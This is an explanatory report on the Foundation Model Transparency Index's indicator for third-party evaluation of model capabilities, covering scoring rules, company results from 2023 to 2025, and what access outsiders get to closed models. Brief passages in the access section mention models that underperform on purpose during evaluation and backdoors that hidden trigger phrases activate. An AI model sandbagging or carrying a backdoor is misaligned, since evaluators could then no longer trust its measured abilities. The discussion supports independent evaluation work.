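# Third-Party Evaluation of Model Capabilities in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

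## What does the indicator ask, and what earns the point?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their most important models. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, that a company trains on broad data and that it or others then adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton designed the index, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs it. Editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In the first two, question 46 of 100 was whether anyone independent of the company had measured what its model can do and whether the company pointed readers to the results. The 2025 edition dropped that question.

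### How the index works

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that AI companies were disclosing less just as their models were reaching more people. Their main example was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The researchers feared a repeat of social media, where companies' secrecy about how they moderated content and shared user data had led to serious harm. To compare AI companies, they borrowed the composite index from the social sciences, where the United Nations uses one to rank countries by human development. They hoped that a public ranking would push companies to disclose more and show legislators where the gaps were.

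The 100 questions, called indicators, fall into three domains. The 32 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power. The 33 model indicators cover the model itself, including its size, capabilities and risks. The 35 downstream indicators cover release and use, from usage policies to the number of people a model affects. The researchers score each company on a single flagship model, giving one point or zero for each indicator. They chose yes-or-no scoring to minimize judgment calls, but they acknowledge that a company that barely meets the requirement gets the same point as one that discloses far more.

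For the 2023 edition, the researchers used only information that the companies had made public by September 15, 2023. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 85.2% of the time, settled the other cases by discussion, and then let the companies contest the results. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, kept the same 100 indicators and thresholds but took the evidence from reports in which each company addressed the indicators one by one.

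A company earns a point for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. A company that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while a company that pays $20 an hour and doesn't disclose it does not. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani defended this as deliberate, arguing that the facts have to come out before regulators and lawmakers can decide what needs to change. Likewise, a company earns the point for outside testing if it links to an independent test, even one in which its model did badly.

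### The five questions on capabilities

Indicator 46 is the last of the model domain's five indicators on capabilities, the specific things a model can do. The five start with easy disclosures and move to harder ones.

Indicator 42 requires only a clear description of several capabilities, and the description may be incomplete. Indicator 43 requires the developer to show those capabilities with examples that a layperson can follow. For indicator 44, the developer must have tested several capabilities rigorously and reported the results no later than the model's initial release. Scores on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, are usually enough. Indicator 45 covers whether outsiders could repeat those measurements. In 2023, fewer companies earned the point for each successive indicator. Stanford CRFM's project web page, *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), lists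 outside evaluation of capabilities among the things on which only a handful of developers were transparent.

The text of indicator 46 is short. The question is "Are the model's capabilities evaluated by third parties?", and two sentences of scoring notes follow. The first defines third parties as entities "significantly or fully independent of the developer". The second sets three conditions, and a company must meet all of them:

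1. A third party has conducted an evaluation of the model's capabilities.
2. The results are publicly available.
3. The developer's own materials disclose the results or refer to them.

The third condition follows from a rule that Bommasani and colleagues applied across the whole index in 2023. A developer had to state the relevant information in its documentation or explicitly point to it there, and got no point if it was vague or failed to link to a key outside document. The indicator therefore doesn't simply measure how much outside testing takes place.

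### What the wording leaves open

Two sentences cannot settle much, and these leave several practical questions to the scorers.

The largest open question is how much independence is enough. The notes set no threshold for "significantly" independent, so it is unclear whether a university laboratory with a research grant from the developer would qualify, or a testing firm that has the developer as a customer. The notes also don't cover who pays for the evaluation or who picks the evaluator. The 2023 paper's advice to companies uses a stricter standard, describing independent auditors as those "not selected by the developer itself". A firm hired by the developer would fail that standard, but the notes to indicator 46 don't include it, so such a firm could plausibly count as a third party.

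The notes also don't specify what access the evaluator must have. A developer would earn the same point whether the evaluator sent a few thousand questions through a paid service or spent months inside the company with access to the model's internals, though an evaluator could learn very different things from the two approaches.

Indicator 46 also sets no timing requirement for outside tests, whereas indicator 44 ties the developer's own tests to the release date. An outside test from many months after launch would count if it appeared in time for the scoring. The point therefore does not show that anyone independent examined the model before its public release.

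A developer's own tests must be "rigorous" and measure more than one capability. The third-party indicator has neither requirement, so a single narrow benchmark would seem to satisfy it.

The researchers generally gave a point to developers that openly said they did not do what an indicator covers, because they considered such a statement transparent in itself. A company that said no outsider had ever evaluated its model would earn the point under this general rule but would clearly fail the first condition of indicator 46. The specific conditions should take precedence, though the notes do not settle this. The researchers add that such admissions were extremely rare.

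### Indicators that are easy to confuse with it

Several other indicators in the 2023 and 2024 editions mention third parties, evaluation or access, and a casual reader of the score tables could confuse them. They differ mainly in whether they require that an outside test has taken place.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Must a third party have run a test? |
|---|---|---|
| 46. Third-party capabilities evaluation | A public outside result that the developer discloses or cites | Yes |
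| 56. Third-party risks evaluation | The same, with room for a justified gap in the results | Yes |
| 49. Third-party evaluation of limitations | Outsiders are able and allowed to test | No |
| 61. Third-party mitigations evaluation | Outsiders are able to test the safeguards | No |
| 45. External reproducibility of capabilities evaluation | Outsiders could repeat the developer's own tests | No |
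| 40. Black-box access | Outsiders can send inputs and read outputs | No |
| 41. Full access | Outsiders can obtain the model's weights | No |

The strangest contrast is with the limitations indicator, which has a different standard even though one benchmark can reveal both capabilities and limitations. The index treats a limitation as something the model cannot do, and a model that solves 60% of a set of problems fails the other 40%. A company earns the limitations point if outsiders could run a test, for instance because the model is available through an API (a programming interface for sending it requests) and the usage policy does not forbid such testing. In 2023, nine of the ten companies met that standard, while three met the one for capabilities. The gap partly reflects how the two indicators are worded.

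Indicator 61 uses the same "could" standard for mitigations, the steps a developer takes to make a model less likely to cause harm. This standard is harder to meet than it looks because an evaluator usually needs a baseline to judge a safeguard, such as a version of the model without it, and ordinary customers rarely have one.

Indicator 56, on risk evaluation, is the most similar. It repeats the three conditions almost word for word, but scorers may accept a justification, from the developer or the third party, for withholding part of the evaluation. The researchers do not explain this exception, but it is probably there because a full account of how a model helps with, say, a biological weapon could itself do damage. The developer still earns no point if it reveals that a risk evaluation took place but nobody publishes the results. The notes for the capabilities indicator contain no such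 exception.

External reproducibility concerns the developer's own tests. The test data must be public, or the developer must describe it well enough for an outsider to build a close substitute. The developer must also describe the procedure fully enough to explain any difference in results. The scorers assume that standard benchmarks meet these requirements. A company can therefore earn the reproducibility point even if no outsider has repeated its tests. A developer that describes its own tests badly can fail to earn the point even if an outside group has published a good evaluation of its model.

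The two access indicators concern only who can access the model. Black-box access covers any reasonable way to query the model, even with limits on the number of queries, if the developer discloses those limits. Full access means that outsiders can get the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Either kind of access makes outside testing easier but isn't evidence that any testing has happened.

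### Three invented cases

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download. Forty universities test it on mathematics, translation and coding and publish their findings. The company's model card, a short document that describes the model and its performance, reports only the company's own results, and nothing else the company publishes mentions the universities. This case easily meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the company gets no point on indicator 46. It would still earn both access points, and the limitations point if its license doesn't restrict testing.

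Suppose a company offers its model only through an API. One university includes the model in a public benchmark, using the same paid service as any other customer, and the company links to the results in its model card. The company earns the point, even if the university tested only a narrow range of skills three months after release.

In the third case, a government institute spends several weeks testing a model before launch, with better access than any university has. The company announces the testing, but neither it nor the institute publishes the results. The company doesn't earn the point, because the second condition isn't met. Classifying the testing as a risk evaluation wouldn't help, since indicator 56 also requires public results. Bommasani and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this is a limitation of an index built on public information. They wrote that disclosure to a government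 or to business customers lies somewhere between secrecy and publication, and can do good even when the public sees nothing.

Of these three models, the one with a single link in its documentation scores, and the two that outsiders examined most thoroughly do not.

### Should citing the result matter?

The argument for the citation condition starts from the fact that the index covers what companies disclose, and a university's paper about a model is not a disclosure by the company. Citing the paper can fairly earn the developer credit because it shows a number the developer did not produce to customers who read the documentation and may never search the academic literature. The developer also takes some ownership of the result, which makes it harder to dismiss later.

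In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues argued that requiring explicit disclosure in general would let anyone re-score a developer in the same way. Without this requirement, two scorers could disagree about indicator 46 only because one had found an obscure conference paper. The researchers also questioned whether public information amounts to transparency if a systematic, high-effort search fails to find it.

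However, the condition means that the indicator scores whether a developer cites outside testing, not how much testing was done. The first invented case shows this most clearly. A subtler problem is selection: a developer can link to the one outside benchmark on which its model does well and ignore nine on which it does badly. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that some companies may hold back their own evaluation results for fear of comparing badly with competitors, and the same fear would give them a reason to leave out unflattering results from outsiders. The point is also easy to earn. The researchers warned that companies might game the index by adding minor details on the easier indicators, and a hyperlink is a very minor detail. Earning the point became even easier in 2024, when a company could cite an outside study for the first time in the report it submitted for scoring.

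The condition seems right for an index of disclosure, and the objections apply mainly to a common way of reading the score. A point on indicator 46 means that at least one outside result exists and that the company acknowledges it. A zero is much less informative, because it could mean that nobody has tested the model, that nobody published the test, or that the company never mentioned a published test. To find out which applies, a reader has to check the written justification that the researchers released with each score.

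The scoring also favored the companies, so the points call for some caution. In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues described themselves as "generally quite generous": they usually rounded half-points up, read company documents with deference, and often awarded points in grey areas. They said the same in 2024 and added that they might round down in future editions. This indicator depends on the undefined word "significantly", so developers probably got the point when an evaluator's independence was doubtful. In 2023 the researchers had sometimes found material in a company's documents that the company itself did not think satisfied an indicator. But in 2024 they took each company's report at face value, so a company that left out an outside evaluation scored zero.

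## Which companies earned the point, and what replaced it in 2025?

In 2023, three of the ten companies earned the point for third-party capabilities evaluation: OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs. In 2024, at least seven of 14 did. In 2025, the researchers replaced the question with new ones about outside risk evaluation and researchers' access, so there is no figure for that year.

### The 2023 scores

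The table shows each company's result on indicator 46 next to its total for the five capabilities questions.

| Company | Flagship model | Weights released? | Capabilities points (of 5) | Third-party point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | 5 | Yes |
| Cohere | Command | No | 3 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | No | 3 | Yes |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Yes | 4 | No |
| Google | PaLM 2 | No | 4 | No |
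| Anthropic | Claude 2 | No | 4 | No |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Yes | 3 | No |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | No | 2 | No |
| Amazon | Titan Text | No | 1 | No |

Nine companies described their model's capabilities, and eight demonstrated them. Six had tested them rigorously by the time of release. Five had tests that outsiders could repeat, but only three had results from an outside evaluator.

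Nine of the ten companies gave outsiders black-box access, so lack of access does not explain the low number. The exception, Inflection, earned none of the three points for access and distributed its model through its own chatbot, Pi.

Hugging Face, Google and Anthropic earned every capabilities point except the one for third-party evaluation. All three had tested their own models and described the tests well enough for others to repeat them. Cohere and AI21 Labs earned the third-party point but missed two of the four supposedly easier ones.

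The three companies that earned the point all kept their model weights private. This is surprising, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without permission. Bommasani and colleagues found that open developers had higher average scores on 17 of the index's 23 subdomains. On the Capabilities subdomain, however, the three open developers averaged 60% and the seven closed ones averaged 63%.

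The citation condition probably explains part of this, since outside tests of an open model earn its developer no point unless the developer mentions them. Meta had also released Llama 2 in July 2023, about two months before the researchers' cutoff, which left little time for outsiders to publish tests and for Meta to cite them. Stable Diffusion 2 generates images, so the standard language benchmarks do not apply to it. With only ten companies, the pattern could also be due to chance.

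### Which outside tests counted

The 2024 edition's transparency reports best show what the scorers accepted, because they give evidence for each score. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the report on GPT-4, cites two sets of exams as evidence for the point. OpenAI used what it called "qualified third-party contractors" for its evaluations on Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, evaluated the model on the Uniform Bar Exam for lawyers.

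The only reference given is OpenAI's own technical report from March 2023, and the scorers noted that OpenAI had disclosed nothing new. GPT-4 was OpenAI's flagship in both editions, and the report was public six months before the 2023 cutoff, so the 2023 point was almost certainly based on the same exams.

This shows that contractors working for the developer can count as "significantly or fully independent" of it, a question the indicator's wording leaves open, although the researchers' 2023 advice to companies set a stricter standard. The outside evaluators also do not seem to need to publish the results themselves, since the scorers accepted results that appeared in the developer's report.

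AI21 Labs earned its 2024 point differently. The only evidence in *AI21 Labs*, a report from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is a sentence stating that CRFM had evaluated Jurassic-2 on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). HELM runs many companies' models through the same tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A HELM evaluation was therefore enough to earn the point, at least in 2024. AI21 was scored on the same model in 2023 and its 2024 entry contains no new disclosure, so HELM may well have earned it the earlier point too. Cohere did not take part in 2024, so it has no later report that might indicate which evaluation earned its point.

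CRFM counts as a third party because it is independent of AI21, which is all the definition requires. But CRFM also runs the transparency index, so AI21 was in effect rewarded for citing a benchmark from the research center that scored it.

The AI21 report also shows how much a company could gain from one outside benchmark, HELM. AI21 disclosed that it had reported no evaluations from before Jurassic-2's release, and it did not earn the point for testing its own model. It still earned the point for external reproducibility because HELM uses standard public benchmarks. The scorers were generous here, since that indicator concerns the developer's own evaluations. AI21 also cited HELM and Amazon for two further points, on whether outsiders could evaluate the model's limitations and whether they could reproduce evaluations of unintentional harm.

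### Company reports replace the search in 2024

Bommasani and colleagues gave three reasons for relying on company reports in 2024 instead of searching public documents themselves. A search could miss information that the company would know where to find. An explicit statement from the company also removes doubt about what it intends to disclose. Finally, the researchers no longer had to do an open-ended search for every company.

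Two researchers again scored each company independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, but companies took a larger part in the process. In 2023, all ten replied to their draft scores and eight contested some of them. In 2024, the researchers again invited challenges and also met virtually with companies, finalizing the scores over two months, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index repository on GitHub. Companies could clarify their reports, and each validated the final version before publication. On average, each company disclosed previously nonpublic information on 16.6 indicators.

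The researchers contacted 19 companies, and 14 submitted reports. The other five were 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI. The average score across all 100 indicators rose from 37 to 58.

### At least seven of 14 in 2024

The combined results for the five capabilities questions show that at least six of the 14 companies earned the point for indicator 46. Together, the companies could earn 70 points on these questions. They averaged 89%, so they earned 62 points and missed eight. Even if all eight missed points were for indicator 46, the other six companies earned it.

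At least seven of the 14 developers earned the point for third-party evaluation. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, and the group of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which the index treats as a single developer, earned all five points, including this one. AI21 Labs also earned it, missing only the point for testing its own model. The other nine developers missed seven points in total, so at least two of them must have earned the third-party point.

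This is a derived minimum, not a published count. The true number is probably higher, because it is unlikely that all nine of those companies earned every point on the other four questions.

### Did outsiders test more, or did companies report more?

The share of companies with the point rose from 30% in 2023 to at least 50% in 2024. Part of the increase could come from the change in which companies were scored, since six were new and two had left. But among the eight developers scored in both years, the number with the point also rose, from two (OpenAI and AI21 Labs) to at least five.

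Three of the eight companies kept the same flagship model, which makes them the most useful comparison. OpenAI and AI21 had the point both times, so they didn't contribute to the rise. Meta gained it for Llama 2, which it had released before the first round of scoring.

Meta's gain may have come from new tests of Llama 2 that outsiders published between the two editions, or from Meta citing tests that already existed, but it cannot have come from a better model. Citing existing tests would have required much less, since one reference in Meta's report would have been enough. Both could also be true, if researchers kept testing a popular open model and Meta was asked about those tests directly under the new procedure.

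The gains by Anthropic and Hugging Face are harder to interpret because their flagship models changed. Anthropic moved from Claude 2 to Claude 3. Hugging Face was first scored on BLOOMZ, which it built with the BigScience collaboration, and then on StarCoder, a model for writing code. The gains could reflect more outside testing of the newer models, better documentation or the new reporting procedure.

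Overall, the 2024 result is good evidence that more companies acknowledged outside evaluations. It is weak evidence that outsiders were doing more of them.

### What replaced the question in 2025

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, kept a subdomain called Capabilities but reduced it to four questions:

- whether the company discloses which capabilities it optimized for in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior
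- whether it evaluated the model's capabilities before release and published the results at release
- whether it discloses the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce the evaluation
- whether it measures and discloses train-test overlap, the extent to which the test material also appeared in the training data

None of these requires third-party testing. The third is stricter than the old version, which did not require code and prompts for standard benchmarks. The fourth is new and addresses overlap between training data and test questions, which can let a model score well without having the skill, whether the developer or an outsider runs the test. No company adequately disclosed this overlap in 2025.

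The closest successors to indicator 46 are in other parts of the index. The table paraphrases their one-line definitions.

| 2025 indicator | What the company has to disclose |
|---|---|
| External risk evaluation | The parties it contracted to evaluate the model's risks |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | The external entities that evaluated the model before deployment |
| Researcher credits | How outsiders can obtain credits to use the model through its API |
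| Specialized access | Whether it provides specialized access to the model |
| Safe harbor | Its policy on legal action against outside evaluators who do good-faith research |

Another new indicator covers coordination with government after deployment.

Five of the 13 companies earned the point for external risk evaluation, five for researcher credits and two for specialized access. Wan and colleagues report that only some companies let third-party evaluators assess their models before release. They also found that Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except those for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and data retention, so Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI on all six of these successor questions.

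External risk evaluation looks most like the old indicator, but it differs in three ways. It covers risks rather than capabilities. It concerns evaluators the company has contracted, whereas the old indicator also covered outsiders who tested a model on their own initiative. Finally, its short definition mentions who the evaluators were but not what they found.

In 2024, CRFM's HELM results for Jurassic-2 earned AI21 a point because an outsider had measured the model and AI21 had disclosed this. A general benchmark run without a contract would not fit any of the new definitions. Neither would the bar exam results for GPT-4, because they measured a skill rather than a risk.

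Capabilities and risks overlap, however. Wan and colleagues merged the old questions on limitations and trustworthiness into the risks subdomain, so "risk" now covers more than it did. An outside test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer also measures a capability, and a company would naturally report it as a risk evaluation. The new questions therefore still cover outside testing of dangerous skills, but not of ordinary ones such as mathematics, translation or legal reasoning.

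The access questions are further from the original indicator. Researcher credits make testing cheaper, specialized access allows deeper testing, and a safe harbor reduces the legal risk for testers. A company could earn all three points without any outsider having tested its model. Going by the short definitions, it might even earn the points for specialized access and safe harbor with an unfavorable answer, such as stating that it gives nobody special access.

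### The reasons for the redesign

On the index's website, Bommasani and colleagues explain the 2025 changes in general terms. They wanted to set a higher standard so that disclosures would be useful, add topics that had become important, and focus more on the companies and less on their technology. Wan and colleagues add that they drew on recent literature and lessons from the earlier editions, and that the index's advisory board and other AI researchers reviewed the new indicators.

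"The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index" explains that one specific question about post-training replaced the two old questions on describing and demonstrating capabilities, and that the capabilities question on train-test overlap is new. Its account of these changes does not mention the third-party question or give a reason for removing it.

The researchers may have dropped the question because it had become too easy. Companies averaged 89% on capabilities in 2024, and a contractor's exam results or a sentence about HELM was enough to earn this point. But the researchers could have tightened the question by requiring a broader evaluation or a more independent evaluator, just as they tightened the one on reproducibility. They may instead have thought outside scrutiny mattered most for risks. In 2025 they also dropped the questions on third-party evaluation of limitations and of mitigations,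 while increasing the number of indicators on outside risk evaluation from one to two.

The removal is still hard to reconcile with the 2025 findings. Wan and colleagues list limited third-party involvement among the problems with how companies evaluate both capabilities and risks, but their index can no longer show how common that problem is for capabilities.

### Why the three editions do not form a series

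The 2023 figure (30%) and the 2024 figure (at least 50%) come from the same question but from evidence gathered in different ways. The 2025 figure (38%) comes from a different question, about external risk evaluation. The three figures therefore do not show that outside evaluation rose and then fell.

The evidence changed again in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers prepared the other six, for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For those six, they searched public documents, as in 2023, and used an AI agent to look for material they had missed. The 2025 scores therefore mix the two earlier methods. This probably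 affects the results, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

All nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025 also had a new flagship model in 2025. Meta, for example, had moved from Llama 2 to Llama 4, and OpenAI from GPT-4 to o3. Even if the question had stayed the same, the researchers could not have compared results for an unchanged model, as they could with Llama 2 in 2024.

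In July 2026 the index's website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. The 2024 scores are therefore the index's most recent on third-party evaluation of capabilities, and all nine of those companies had replaced the scored models by 2025.

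## What access can outsiders get to a closed model, and what can they test with it?

With a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, most outsiders can only send inputs to the released version and read its outputs. This is enough to run most ordinary capability benchmarks, but it doesn't show what the model could do without its safeguards or whether its training data included the test questions. A few selected evaluators get deeper access, and researchers disagree about how much access a serious evaluation needs.

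### The case for controlled access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, released in stages, hosted on the developer's website, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels let outsiders study a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over misuse. Intermediate levels don't always keep a model's weights private. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

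*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for the middle of this range. Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled interface and never receive a copy. The developer limits who may use it and for what, and stops users from modifying or rebuilding the model to escape those limits.

The argument depends on a model being both a tool and a piece of information. Because a model is information, a developer that releases one cannot take it back or stop recipients from passing it on. Withholding part of it does not help much. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive outputs from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they released the model without the code that produces text. Users then either could not run it or found substitute code online and had full use of it. A developer that hosts its model, by contrast, can watch how people use it, change the rules and block users.

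Shevlane wanted these interfaces to serve researchers as well as customers. A researcher could, for instance, upload an analysis tool for the developer to run on the model, and receive the results without seeing the weights. The developer would then decide who may examine its own product, an objection Shevlane answered by suggesting that governments or independent bodies could set a minimum level of access for researchers.

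### What each kind of access allows

An outsider can use a public API to send thousands of questions automatically and score the answers. This works for any skill that shows in the output, such as mathematics, translation or coding. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 AI researchers, and concluded that this basic access was enough for many evaluations. Of the six papers that relied only on an API, five were evaluations. But a public API does not allow testing before release, and the released model may refuse questions it could answer. The developer may also withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the test.

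Free credits pay for larger samples but do not allow new kinds of measurement. If a model answers 60% of 400 questions correctly, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and halving it takes four times as many questions. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments large enough for statistical significance could get expensive. Higher rate limits, which let a researcher send more requests per minute or day, also make larger samples practical, but neither credits nor higher limits reduce refusals.

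Access to output probabilities lets outsiders make some measurements with far fewer queries. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. Suppose it has a 70% chance of picking the right letter on a multiple-choice question. An outsider who sees only the answers needs more than 300 tries to estimate that figure to within five points, but one who sees the probabilities can read it directly. The gain is smaller for a model that reasons at length before answering, because the final probability depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

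The full text of that reasoning can also help evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). They still cannot tell from it how well the model would have done with full effort.

To better estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities, an evaluator might use fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. This can bring out abilities that the model rarely shows, but the results are hard to interpret because the model may have learned the skill from the new examples. An evaluator testing for dangerous skills would also need the developer to accept training data that a commercial service might filter out.

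The most direct way for outsiders to avoid refusals is to test a version of the model without safety training, known as a "helpful-only" model. This matters most when testing dangerous skills and probably adds little to a test of translation or algebra. It cannot show how the public product would behave with its safeguards on.

Early checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. They let evaluators see how a skill develops and start testing sooner, but the results may not hold for the finished model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly even in the last 20 business days before release.

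An evaluator with access to the weights inside a secure facility can examine and alter the model's internal computations. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods can uncover dangerous capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs miss. However, outsiders without this access cannot repeat the work. In 2023, one researcher also told Bucknall and Trager that no method for reading a model's abilities from its internals could yet support confident claims about safety.

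If a model's weights can be downloaded, it is no longer closed, and anyone with the hardware can do most of this without permission, on a version the developer cannot change. But Solaiman notes that the largest models are too big for ordinary computers, and that a downloadable model may still come without its training data.

### Is black-box access enough?

Charnock and colleagues also count queries to a helpful-only model or an early checkpoint as black-box access, so an evaluator described as having it may have considerably more access than a paying customer.

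Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued against relying on black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. According to Charnock and colleagues (2026), black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. Evaluators can't try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones they think of. If a backdoor responds only to one odd phrase, a million ordinary questions will probably miss it. An evaluator who can see the model's internals has more ways to search. The 2026 paper is not independent support for this view, since Casper co-wrote both papers.

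*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the strengths of black-box tests. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. The same test works on models with different internal designs, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

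These positions conflict less than they seem to. A model that passes a well-designed black-box test can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. For most of the skills that the transparency index's old question covered, such as passing a bar exam, a success is informative, so black-box access is adequate. Black-box evidence is weakest when the reassuring result is a failure, as in tests of whether a model is too weak to help build a weapon.

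Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would go further than the commercial ones. It would offer:

- information about the model's size, training data and fine-tuning
- output probabilities and a choice of sampling methods, the rules for picking each next piece of text
- old versions that stay available after newer ones come out
- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

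They left out direct access to the model's internals because they considered it too sensitive while the methods that use it were so new. Researchers who were more trusted would get more access, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified.

Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the stakes, with black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, partial access to internals for large jumps in capability, and full access where a release decision depends on the result. They also treat time as part of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had no more than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three weeks or less usually leaves no room to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The scheme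 seems sensible, but it is based on a literature review and expert discussions, not on an experiment comparing the levels of access. It is also circular, because a company has to judge how capable its model is before deciding how thoroughly outsiders may check.

### What developers object to

The most serious objection to deep access is that it could enable theft of the model. Bucknall and Trager accept that someone with comprehensive access to a model's internal activity could approximately reconstruct its weights. Even output probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. A dishonest evaluator could also misuse the access, for example by asking a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack.

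Trade secrets can leak even when evaluators are honest. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another, and even knowing a model's size can give competitors a target. Deeper access also takes staff time, because employees have to set up the safeguards and supervise the work, which may delay a release.

Evaluators can do much of this work without taking the weights away. An API can expose selected internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or evaluators can work on site. Temporary accounts and activity logs reduce the security risk further. RUSI, a British defense think tank, likewise recommends time-limited access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which includes a matrix that matches types of access to security risks. According to Charnock and colleagues, more ambitious tools, such as secure enclaves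 that let two parties compute on data without revealing it to each other, were still too slow and cumbersome for routine use in early 2026.

Companies can use confidentiality agreements and contracts that set out what an evaluator may do. A dedicated contact person and common standards would save some staff time. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably handle the risks, largely because other industries already use them. Their argument is plausible for leaks and staffing, but less reassuring for theft of the weights, which a company cannot undo by suing.

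Confidentiality also reduces transparency, because the evaluators with the deepest access may be able to tell the public the least. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that researchers who rely on sensitive information may be unable to publish all their results.

### The same model scored 70% and 100%

Even when outsiders have generous access, the scores they get depend on the test setup. The software that connects a model to a test, known as a harness, determines what the model sees at each step and what it can carry over to the next. The harness can matter a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

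In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The GPT-6.2 Astra model got this score with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness, a figure Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous model, explains the difference. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapted harness, so the setup made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

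Both numbers are valid. The standard harness is better for comparisons because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The adapted harness uses features that OpenAI built for its model, so its score comes closer to what a developer can get from the model. But comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, did this when they compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

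ARC Prize has said it will report both scores on its leaderboard and label them clearly. The old indicator on third-party evaluation did not require this.

### What outsiders cannot see

The biggest limitation of an outside capability test is usually the lack of access to training data. From the outputs alone, an outsider often cannot tell whether a model has a skill or is recalling test questions from its training. This weakens the main strength of black-box testing, because a success proves ability only if the questions were new to the model. Overlap between the test and the training data can inflate a score, refusals can lower it, and an outsider may not know by how much.

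If companies do not adequately disclose how much their training data overlaps with test questions, outsiders can still write new questions and keep them private. ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set of games for its scores. This helps, but a closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, so testers have to send their questions to those servers. Downloadable weights do not solve the overlap problem if the developer withholds the training data. Bucknall and Trager describe a compromise that would let researchers make a limited number of queries to check whether a given text is in the training set. This would catch exact copies of a question, but probably not paraphrases.

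Missing information about the model also makes it hard to explain a score. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behavior to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way. Another group could not measure the effect of one training method because they did not know whether two OpenAI models shared the same base model. Sometimes a company offers only an assurance, which gives outsiders little to check. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

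### Researcher access programs in 2026

The programs open to ordinary researchers mostly reduce the cost of public access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give free API credits, and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists evaluations and benchmarks as areas of particular interest.

| Program | Who may apply | What they receive | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
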